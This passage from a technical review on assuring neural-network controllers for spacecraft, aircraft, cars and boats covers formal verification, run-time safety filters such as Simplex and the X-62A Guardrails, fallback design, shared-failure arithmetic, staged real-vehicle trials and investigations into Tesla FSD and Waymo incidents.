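$$V(x) \ge \alpha \quad \text{at every unsafe state}$$

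The spacecraft starts with $V$ at or below $\beta$, and every step lowers it, so $V$ never reaches $\alpha$. $V$ also can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must reach the goal.

The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate network had two of 30. The researchers trained both networks together, used a verifier to find states that violated the certificate's conditions, added those states to the training data and repeated the process for up to 12 hours. The basic method produced one proof in 25 attempts, for starting positions within 1 m of the target along each axis. Fixing the certificate's values in the goal and unsafe regions in advance extended the range to 3 m. A chain of five certificates, each proving that the spacecraft would reach the region covered by the next, extended it to 11 m in a little over nine hours. The original version of the problem had starting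 positions up to 150 m away.

The proof guarantees arrival, but its bound on the arrival time is too loose to be useful. With $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$, the bound is ten million steps for each unit by which $V$ can fall. In simulation, similar controllers docked in about 50 to 60 steps.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues used k-induction to show that, after some number of steps, either the spacecraft's distance to the target or its speed has fallen. They divided the states into 71 regions, and the verifier proved this property in all of them, with $k$ between 1 and 12. The speed can't keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must eventually move towards the target, but they did not prove that it keeps approaching until it arrives.

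Mandal and colleagues had to change the policy before even this proof was possible. The original network had two layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the verifier found paths that led steadily away from the target before turning back. They cut the layers to 20 neurons each, removed two inputs and rewarded more direct approaches.

Reachability analysis gave no useful guarantee. The forward analysis didn't find a sequence of sets that ended inside the goal, and the backward analysis couldn't produce large enough sets of earlier states. Another analysis divided the states into a grid and recorded which cells could lead to which others. Every cell appeared to have a path out of the region, and many paths formed loops. Some of these paths were artefacts of the grid, because a path through the cells can join movements that no spacecraft could make in sequence.

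Verifiers have improved since. One benchmark in the 2026 competition concerns the stability of a learned controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. The two leading tools settled all 80 queries, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The benchmark models the vehicle with a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor's dynamics, so the proofs apply to that network rather than to the dynamics it imitates.

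### Proofs about a model of the vehicle

The main objection to all these proofs is that they apply to a model of the vehicle rather than the vehicle itself. For example, the first simulator for the waste-collecting catamaran left out the limit on how fast its thrusters could respond. Even a correct proof based on that model would not have stopped the boat from overshooting its turns.

The usual reply is to treat the model's error as a bounded disturbance, as Sangeerth and colleagues did with the gap between a model and a simulator. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a verifier for vehicles under neural control, includes a set of permitted disturbances in its definition of the system. In a simple form, each step becomes

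$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)) + w_t, \qquad w_t \in W$$

and the proof has to hold for every sequence of disturbances from the set $W$. It then covers the real vehicle for as long as the vehicle's next state differs from the model's prediction by no more than $W$ allows.

If disturbances can move the car by up to 0.1 m per step, the halving policy brings it to within 0.2 m of the lane centre instead of all the way there. If the car has 0.5 m of room on each side, the policy can tolerate disturbances of up to 0.25 m per step, because it brings a car 0.5 m from the centre to 0.25 m, and the disturbance can push the car back to 0.5 m at most.

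This reply works only if the team can show that the measured model error stays within $W$. That takes tests on the vehicle, which usually give a statistical answer. A larger $W$ is easier to justify but makes the property harder to prove. An effect such as the catamaran's thruster limit might require a very large $W$, because the thrust can be wrong for two seconds at a time. Adding the thruster's current output to the model as another state variable would be more accurate but would make the proof harder to compute.

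The proof also needs enough margin to absorb the disturbances. The spacecraft certificate guarantees only that $V$ falls by at least $10^{-7}$ per step. If $V$ changed by one unit per metre, a position error of a ten-millionth of a metre could cancel that fall. The actual decrease may be larger in most states, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### Where camera input leaves proof

Camera input makes a closed-loop proof harder because no simple equation gives the image a camera would record in each state. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a generator, a network that produces an image from the vehicle's state and a few other inputs. The verifier then analyses the generator, the policy and the vehicle model together.

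The standard aviation example is a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway centreline. Its state has two variables, sideways position and heading error, and its images are only 8 by 16 grey pixels. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers had verified this system by 2025. A related benchmark in the 2026 competition joins the generator and the controller into a network of about 203,000 parameters. Tools must determine whether the network's output stays close to a simple linear formula, and nine tools settled all 60 queries.

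Akinwande and colleagues worked on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Its state is also two-dimensional, with distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels. One network estimates the distance from the image, and another, with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove or disprove safety in each:

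| Generator | Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, 430,000 parameters | Earlier method (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, 430,000 parameters | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, 29,000 parameters | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Working backwards from a collision settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells for grey images. Nearly all the undecided cells for colour images had not yet been analysed.

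Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller, so we learn little about the policy from them. At the model's full braking of 7.9 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 m to stop. No controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starting states, and the verifier found about 35% of the cells unsafe. The result is most useful for setting the operating domain, because it shows the distances and speeds at which the policy can safely take control.

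These proofs are far from covering a real car. Both the taxiing and the braking models set the disturbance to zero, so the proofs do not account for errors in the vehicle model. They also cover only the images that the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues trained theirs on simulated images with varying conditions such as lighting, and state that no formal guarantee links the generator to a real camera. The stress test by Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer forced an aircraft off a taxiway with small brightness changes to individual pixels, which a generator with a few inputs for lighting would be unlikely to reproduce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces only one image for each state, which makes verification easier but leaves out changes in light and weather.

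The computation needed for a proof grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of state variables. In about ten GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues proved 120 cells safe when a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters estimated the distance. They proved only 10 cells safe with a 1.73-million-parameter network that uses attention, a mechanism common in recent vision models, although its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. A grid with 100 divisions per variable has 10,000 cells for two state variables and a trillion for six.

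Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider it generally intractable to verify one faithful model of a complete system. They recommend dividing the system into parts, each with stated assumptions and guarantees. For example, a team could prove that a controller keeps a car in its lane if the position estimate is always within 0.3 m of the true position, then measure how often the camera system meets that limit. The overall claim would be statistical because it depends on those measurements. A policy that turns images directly into steering commands has no position estimate to check, so the team would have to redesign it before using this approach.

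## Monitors, backup controllers and safety filters on board

A team that can't prove a policy safe can still limit what the policy can make the vehicle do by adding run-time assurance, an on-board system that overrides or alters the policy's commands when the vehicle nears a safety limit. Much of the safety argument then depends on parts that are simpler than the network and easier to check. These parts help only if they act early enough and don't fail for the same reasons as the policy.

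### Fixed limits on commands

The simplest protection clips each command to a fixed range and limits how fast it can change:

$$|u_t| \le u_{\max}, \qquad |u_t - u_{t-1}| \le r\,\Delta t$$

Here $u_t$ is the command at step $t$, $r$ is the highest permitted rate and $\Delta t$ is the time between commands. The code is short enough to test thoroughly, and it stops a policy from swinging a rudder from one side to the other in a single step. The limits also change how the vehicle responds, so the training simulator has to include them, which the first simulator for Batista and colleagues' catamaran did not.

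A limit on commands doesn't limit where the vehicle goes. A gentle descent command will fly an aircraft into the ground if the policy holds it long enough. A range of steering commands that suits one speed can be dangerous at another. A car turning at a junction may need to follow a curve of 10 m radius, but at 30 m/s that curve would require a sideways acceleration of 90 m/s², about ten times what tyres can provide on a dry road. Engineers can make the steering limit depend on speed, but to enforce a limit on position or altitude, they have to predict the vehicle's motion.

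### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the learned policy with a simpler, better understood backup controller. A monitor leaves the policy in control only while the backup could still bring the vehicle to safety. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control systems while they are running.

Suppose an aircraft has to stay above an altitude floor, and its backup controller pulls up. The aircraft is descending at $v$ = 100 m/s. The override takes $\tau$ = 1 s to take effect, and the pull-up then gives a net upward acceleration of $a$ = 3 g, or 29.4 m/s². Before the descent stops, the aircraft loses

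$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 100 + 170 = 270 \text{ m}$$

The monitor therefore has to act at least 270 m above the floor. The height needed rises quickly with the rate of descent:

| Rate of descent | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 50 m | 42 m | 92 m |
| 100 m/s | 100 m | 170 m | 270 m |
| 150 m/s | 150 m | 382 m | 532 m |

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes a design for uncrewed aircraft that separates the "predefined bounds", which are limits the aircraft must not cross, such as a minimum altitude, from the "trigger threshold", where the monitor activates the backup. If the aircraft crosses a predefined bound, the run-time assurance has failed, whatever the policy did. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

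They must also calculate the system's coverage, the set of conditions in which the protection works:

$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{\text{RF},i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{\text{M},j}\Big)$$

The set $D_{\text{RF},i}$ contains the conditions in which backup $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, and $D_{\text{M},j}$ contains those in which monitor $j$ can detect trouble. A condition is covered if at least one backup and one monitor work in it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, add that the monitor must be able to trigger a suitable backup. The policy's operating domain is limited to covered conditions.

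The monitor and backup also need protection from the policy's software. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) divided one chip into two isolated parts. One ran the neural network under Linux, and the other ran the monitor and backup and controlled the sensors and actuators. Neural networks on graphics processors can vary widely in how long they take to respond, and this design can switch to the backup when a command is late or unsafe. Nesti and colleagues tested it on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

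The main drawback of Simplex is that the monitor switches to the backup controller earlier than necessary. Engineers usually can't calculate exactly where the backup can recover, so they use a smaller region where they can prove that it will. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this early switching by calculating separate regions in advance for different conditions and backup controllers. On board, the monitor only looks up the regions that apply. Its decisions took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. The system also protected a real wheeled robot driven by a policy trained through behaviour cloning.

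### Filters that alter commands gradually

A Simplex switch takes all control from the policy, even when the smaller correction made by a safety filter would be enough. Many filters use a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive when the vehicle is in a safe state $x$ and zero at the edge of the safe region. (The barrier functions used in proofs often have the opposite sign.) At each step, the filter finds the command $u$ closest to the policy's command that satisfies

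$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the altitude floor, let $h$ be the height that would remain above the floor after a full pull-up. In a steady descent at 100 m/s, this margin shrinks by 100 m every second. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second, the filter starts altering commands when the margin reaches 200 m, at which point the aircraft is 470 m above the floor. With $\alpha$ = 2 per second, it starts when the aircraft is 320 m above the floor and has to correct more sharply.

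The choice of $h$ matters more than the choice of $\alpha$. If $h$ were just the height above the floor, the filter with $\alpha$ = 0.5 would permit a descent of 100 m/s down to 200 m above the floor. The aircraft needs 270 m to stop descending, so it would end up 70 m below the floor. The condition would require a stronger pull-up than the aircraft can perform.

For most vehicles, nobody can write down a suitable $h$ as a formula. The backup-set method calculates it on board by simulating the backup manoeuvre. A state is safe if the manoeuvre, started from that state, stays within all limits and ends in a set of states where the vehicle can remain safe. As a formula,

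$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{\, \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h\big(\varphi(\theta,x)\big),\; h_b\big(\varphi(T,x)\big) \right\}$$

Here $\varphi(\theta,x)$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, $T$ is the length of the prediction, $h$ is positive within the limits, and $h_b$ is positive in the safe final set. A positive $h_I$ means the manoeuvre succeeds with some margin. In the example, an aircraft 400 m above the floor descending at 100 m/s has a margin of 130 m.

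### Guardrails on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used this method on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight controls. Finding the closest safe command would have required calculating how $h_I$ changes with each of the model's eight state variables, which takes a lot of computing. Their filter, Guardrails, instead mixes the incoming command $u_d$ with the backup command $u_b$:

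$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_d + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max\{0,\,h_I\}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the filter takes over. When the margin is large, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the incoming command passes through almost unchanged. At the edge of the safe region, $\lambda$ is one and the backup has full control, so the mixed command keeps the vehicle inside the region if the model is correct.

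The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180°, in whichever direction was shorter. It keeps the aircraft between its altitude limits and turns it away from a geofence, but it needs a lot of room. In a steady level turn at speed $V$ and bank angle $\phi$, the radius is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g \tan\phi}$$

At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, the turn radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft flying straight at the fence has to start the turn at least that far away, and farther out to allow time to roll.

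A human pilot, rather than a learned policy, flew 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024 and tried to break the limits. In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried to climb above the ceiling and then descend below the floor. In another, Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to a geofence, and the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards it. Other tests combined the limits, including a ten-minute test in which the pilot repeatedly tried to break them.

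Singletary and colleagues report that every safety constraint was satisfied, and the aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or a geofence. But their measurements show that the load on the aircraft overshot its limits by fractions of a g. They had enforced the load limits only by clipping the command, assuming that the load would follow it smoothly without overshooting, but the real response was more complicated. They suggest leaving a margin inside the limit or using a better model of the actuators.

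These flights are good evidence that a filter based on a simplified model can work on a full-size aircraft, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would fail. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of flights, 14 successes would only show that the failure rate is below about 19%. The model also ignores wind. In the example above, a 15 m/s wind could carry the aircraft about 280 m closer to the fence during the quarter turn that brings it parallel.

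The mathematical guarantee holds whether a pilot or a learned policy gives the commands, as long as tiny changes in the aircraft's state don't make the commands jump. A policy could still be a harder test than a pilot because it can change its commands many times a second, which could excite the fast motions that the simplified model omits.

### Safety trips and ground-collision avoidance

The X-62A has a much older protection system called safety trips. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, it dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Calspan (2005), a company that worked on the aircraft, says the automatic monitor has four redundant channels. The Air Force left the trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft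 in 2022, and they protected the aircraft on later flights with learned agents.

The trips follow the Simplex pattern, with a person taking over at the end. They can protect the aircraft from an untested controller because they don't depend on how it works. But each trip ends the experiment, which is a problem when testing near the limits. Guardrails' load limit was intended partly to avoid setting them off.

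Automatic ground-collision avoidance has the longest record in service. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The F-16 has carried it since 2014. In December 2026, a Lockheed Martin executive credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy will start installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

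Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports that testing up to 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent samples of the dives met in service, the failure rate per pull-up would have an upper bound of about 0.18%. The record matters for learned controllers because the system responds to a dive regardless of its cause, and a faulty policy can require the same response as an unconscious pilot. However, the system protects only against hitting the ground, and a policy can cause many other kinds of accident.

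### What counts as a safe fallback

Both the Simplex switch and the backup-set method need a condition in which the vehicle can safely remain. That condition differs between aircraft, cars and boats.

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight. Level flight is a good fallback for a few minutes if there is no high ground or traffic ahead, but it uses fuel, so a pilot or another automatic system eventually has to land the aircraft. Guardrails' level turn is safe beside a single straight fence because the aircraft ends up flying away from it. Inside a closed boundary, the aircraft would reach another side and have to keep turning. Some uncrewed aircraft use a harsher fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study of a cargo drone that would deliberately end its flight if it crossed its geofence, so that it couldn't reach a populated area. A drone with rotors can stop in the air.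 In earlier tests of the Guardrails method, a quadrotor braked to a stop from over 100 km/h without crossing a geofence.

To stop safely, a car needs a clear road for its whole stopping distance. At 30 m/s, with a delay of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², that distance is 79 m, so the monitor must be able to detect obstacles that far away. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Perception Simplex, which pairs a learned perception system with a conventional obstacle detector that uses laser measurements. The conventional detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance $x$ if the obstacle's height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The range of this guarantee limits the car's safe speed. If it extends to 60 m for the smallest obstacle that matters, a car with the same delay and braking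 should not exceed about 26 m/s.

Stopping also isn't safe everywhere. A car that stops in a motorway lane or on a level crossing can be hit by another vehicle or a train. Stopping out of the traffic is a better fallback, but the backup controller then needs to steer, find the edge of the road and check for other vehicles, which makes it more complex and harder to verify.

A boat drifts when its thrusters are shut down. Batista and colleagues' catamaran drifted at 0.34 m/s, which would take it about 200 m in ten minutes. Holding position as a fallback requires working thrusters, a position estimate and enough power to match the current. A boat with two rear propellers can't push itself sideways, so it has to point into the current first. No controller can hold a boat in place if the current exceeds its top speed, so the operating domain should exclude such currents. A team also has to plan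 for a failed thruster or position sensor, because the fallback depends on both.

### Chattering and needless interventions

Chattering is rapid switching between the policy and the backup. Suppose the policy keeps pushing an aircraft's nose down near the altitude floor. The backup pulls up until the margin is positive, then the policy regains control and pushes down again. Designers usually prevent this by requiring a larger margin for giving control back than for taking it away, or by keeping the backup in control for a minimum time. ASTM recommends that designers prevent frequent switching and requires them to prevent harmful jolts when control changes.

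Safety filters can also chatter when small changes in state near the safety limit repeatedly turn the constraint on and off, which Jäger and colleagues note wears out actuators. Blending smooths the commands, but it didn't fully solve the problem in the Guardrails flights. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently as $\lambda$ rose and fell. Giving the backup more control near the limit would have reduced the bouncing, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some authority.

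Guardrails also began to act further from the floor than necessary. Such caution can disrupt a vehicle that operates all day. If a policy gets into real danger once in 1,000 hours and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 10 hours, there are 100 needless interventions for every useful one. On a motorway, each could be an unexpected stop. ASTM therefore recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification. A later trigger reduces false alarms but leaves less room for error in the recovery.

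### Wrong measurements and shared failures

Every calculation so far assumes that the measurements of the vehicle's state are exact. If the measured altitude could be 20 m too high and the true rate of descent could be 5 m/s above the measured 100 m/s, the required height above the floor rises from 270 m to about 312 m. This margin covers small errors but not a complete sensor failure. ASTM requires a separate component to check the inputs before the monitor and backup use them. This component rejects impossible values and compares measurements that should agree. For example, if an altimeter shows a constant height while another sensor shows a fast descent, at least one of them is wrong.

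Faults that affect both the policy and the monitor are especially dangerous, and a common calculation hides them. Suppose a policy fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one failure in 10,000. If the two are independent, the rate of unprotected failures is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

Now suppose that 1% of the policy's failures come from a faulty sensor that the monitor also uses, and that the monitor misses all of these. The rate becomes

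$$10^{-3} \times \left(0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 10^{-4}\right) \approx 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

This rate is 100 times the first estimate. Improving the monitor hardly helps, because even one that caught every other failure would still miss these common-cause failures and leave the rate at $10^{-5}$.

Testing can't easily rule out a shared fault. To bring the total down to about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, the shared fault would have to cause no more than one in 10,000 policy failures. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 policy failures with no shared fault among them. At one policy failure per 1,000 hours, that would take 30 million hours of operation.

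A team therefore has to design the monitor to fail independently of the policy. Bansal and colleagues favour different algorithms or different types of sensor over copies of the same software. A laser detector and a camera network won't make all the same mistakes, though heavy rain may affect both. Shared power, clocks, maps and maintenance can also make the policy and the monitor fail together, so assessors should trace each of these to its source for both.

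Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor and the backup must also have the assurance level that the policy's function would otherwise require, which is the highest level if the function's failure would be catastrophic. If the target is one catastrophic failure per billion hours and the policy fails once in 1,000 hours, the protection may fail at most once in every million times it is needed. The 1,670 pull-ups without a failure support a failure rate limit of only about one in 560, so the rest of the argument would have to come from design and analysis.

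### Policies that lean on the filter

The same arithmetic applies to a policy that relies on its filter in normal operation. Hobbs and colleagues suggested either penalising unsafe moves in training or training with a filter in place. The filter makes training safer but can also remove the consequences of bad commands. If a policy earns full reward for heading straight at a geofence because the filter always turns the vehicle in time, the reward does not train it to turn earlier.

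If such a policy needs the filter ten times an hour instead of once in 1,000 hours, and the filter still misses one case in 10,000, the failure rate rises from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ per hour. The filter is then part of the ordinary controller, and the vehicle no longer has a backup.

Training without the filter creates a different problem. The filter's corrections change how the vehicle responds, so the policy would first experience them in service. A reasonable compromise is to train with the filter but subtract a penalty for each correction:

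$$r' = r - c\,\lVert u_{\text{filtered}} - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. A team should then test the policy in simulation with the filter on and off, and report how often the filter intervenes. A test report that only counts accidents with the filter on can't distinguish a good policy from a poor one that the filter keeps rescuing. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for a poorly designed function.

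### Choosing between two driving systems

Some self-driving cars run a learned driving system and a conventional one at the same time. At an industry summit in September 2026, Matt Cragun of the chipmaker NVIDIA described a design in which each system proposes a trajectory and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time. The learned system uses Alpamayo, a model that reasons about traffic step by step. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), which covers the talk, also reports a PwC consultant's view that most developers now combine rules for safety constraints with a learned system that judges the situation.

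Arbitration is harder than Simplex switching. A Simplex monitor only has to check whether the backup can still recover, whereas an arbitration layer has to compare two plans for ordinary driving, both of which may be wrong. The account of NVIDIA's design doesn't give the selection rule or any failure rates, so it isn't yet evidence that the arrangement is safe. An assessor would need to know which checks every chosen trajectory must pass and what the car does if neither trajectory passes.

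The layer should usually select one plan instead of averaging them. If one system plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, averaging the plans steers the car straight into it. Jäger and colleagues raise a similar objection to blended controllers in general, because two reasonable commands can cancel each other out. Guardrails avoids this problem at the edge of the safe region, where only the backup has control. Repeatedly switching between the two plans could also steer the car into the obstacle, so the layer should favor the plan it chose first.

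The arbitration layer can also miss a hazard if it checks both trajectories against the same list of obstacles, because an obstacle missing from that list makes both look safe. Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use one learned output, the position of the lane, under stated conditions. They treat lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output. Under that definition, both can still use the same sensor, and a fault in it could affect both.

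Their design also offers an alternative to stopping the car whenever the learned system proposes an unsafe plan. The safety layer sends back the constraint that the plan violated and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the same check, the safety layer accepts it. Otherwise, it uses its own safe action. This could avoid many needless stops, but replanning takes time. A car at 30 m/s travels another 3 m towards the obstacle every 100 ms, so the safety layer has to start braking while the car still has room to stop.

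## Staged trials on the real vehicle and monitoring in service

A safety filter or backup controller limits what a policy can make a vehicle do, but only trials on the vehicle show how well the policy and its safeguards work together. Teams run these trials in stages and give the policy more authority at each one. They keep monitoring the vehicle in service because some faults are too rare to appear in trials and every software update can add new faults.

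### Five stages of trials

The table gives a typical sequence, with examples of what a team might require before each stage and what should stop it.

| Stage | Before it starts | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Final software in simulation | The weights are frozen and the policy has passed the developers' tests | A broken safety limit, or outputs that differ from those on the training computer |
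| Final hardware in simulation | The software has passed every planned scenario | A late or missing command |
| Policy runs on the vehicle without authority | Commands arrive on time and all signals are logged | Inputs outside the training range, or a command that would have broken a limit |
| Limited authority at low energy | The operator's cut-off and the backup controller work on the vehicle | Any takeover, or motion that differs from simulation by more than an agreed margin |
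| Wider conditions under a safety operator | A planned number of low-energy runs without a stop | The same, or conditions outside the operating domain |

After a stop, the team should go back to the earliest stage that could have revealed the fault. If the simulator can't reproduce the fault, the team has to correct the simulator first.

Tests on the final hardware can catch timing faults. In early flights described in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, telemetry arrived 10 to 20 times a second, although the policy had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. A test on the ground could have caught this mismatch.

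When a policy runs without authority, a person or a conventional controller drives while the policy calculates commands that the vehicle does not carry out. This checks sensors, timing and logging in real conditions at very little risk. But the test is open-loop, so close agreement with the driver is weak evidence that the policy can recover from its own errors.

For a car, low energy means low speed. A car has 36 times as much kinetic energy at 30 m/s as at 5 m/s, and braking at 7 m/s², it needs 64 m to stop instead of 1.8 m. An aircraft can't slow down much without stalling, so its team starts with gentle manoeuvres at a height that gives the pilot time to recover. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the crew would try every scenario in simulation first, and the limits would leave room for a safety pilot to recover either aircraft after a violation.

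Trials should also continue past the point where a simulated run would end. The interception team flew six engagements against a stationary virtual target before trying a moving one. Simulated engagements had stopped when the aircraft reached the target, but in flight the policy stayed in control afterwards, and in three of the six engagements it turned aggressively to find the target again. The team suspected that a poor estimate of the target's position had affected one flight, but they couldn't check because they hadn't logged the estimate.

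The number of runs in each stage should depend on the claim the team wants to make. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 20 leads to a stop, the team needs 59 runs in a row without a stop.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expands in similar stages. In July 2026, it was testing a new car model with a specialist on board and preparing to drive without a specialist in four new cities, where only employees would ride at first.

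### Takeover time and the investigations of Tesla's system

A safety operator can prevent an accident only if there is time to notice the failure and correct it. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) towards a stopped vehicle and the policy doesn't brake. If the driver takes $\tau$ = 2 s to notice and press the pedal, and the car then brakes at $a$ = 7 m/s², it needs

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 60 + 64 = 124 \text{ m}$$

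The driver can't tell that anything is wrong until the policy should have started braking. A policy that normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s², starts 150 m away, so if it fails to brake, the driver can still stop with 26 m to spare. A policy that normally brakes at 5 m/s² starts 90 m away, and the same driver would hit the vehicle at about 22 m/s. An operator therefore gives less protection when the policy normally acts late.

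Steering faults leave even less time. If a fault accelerates the car sideways at $a$ and the driver then corrects at $a_c$, the car moves sideways by about

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\tau^2\left(1 + \frac{a}{a_c}\right)$$

With $a$ = 1 m/s², $a_c$ = 3 m/s² and a takeover time of 2 s, the car moves 2.7 m sideways. A car in the middle of a motorway lane typically has about 0.9 m on each side, so the driver would have to take over within 1.2 s. To allow 2 s, the team would have to limit the sideways acceleration to 0.4 m/s², but at this speed even a gentle bend of 1 km radius needs 0.9 m/s². Early trials at speed therefore need empty space on both sides.

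Two US investigations concern this problem in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened one in October 2025 into cars that ran red lights or drove in the wrong direction. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million vehicles. Some cars appeared to move into an opposing lane, giving the driver little notice or chance to intervene. Others stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction. Several incidents happened at one junction in Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action there.

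The other investigation covers nine crashes in glare, airborne dust and similar conditions, one of them fatal. FSD should detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras and warn the driver. In these crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. At motorway speed, a car travels 30 m in one second, so an alert one second before impact leaves less than half the distance needed to brake, even without counting the driver's reaction time. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is usually the last step before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

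These investigations don't give a crash rate because they include no count of miles driven with FSD. NHTSA also believes it may have missed crashes, since limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

Remote assistants can also introduce errors. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, reports that the assistant answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were out. Five human drivers also passed it, and nobody was hit. A safety case that relies on remote help therefore has to include the assistant's error rate.

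### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A has carried learned policies closer to another crewed aircraft than any other vehicle discussed so far. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme begun in 2019 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In August 2020, a policy trained in simulation beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight.

The first flights took place from 1 to 16 December 2022. According to AFRL, agents from ACE and from an Air Force programme flew against simulated opponents on 12 test flights. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes. They could also change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours, which an official credited to the aircraft's safety trips.

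DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it does not describe. The programme had planned to fly small-scale aircraft first but skipped that stage, saving a year or more. This was reasonable with a safety pilot on board and automatic protection already in place, but a team without either should not do the same.

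In 2023, the agents flew against a real, piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, two aircraft on a head-on collision course would hit each other 1.1 seconds later. A safety pilot could do very little in that time, so safety also depended on planning how the aircraft would pass.

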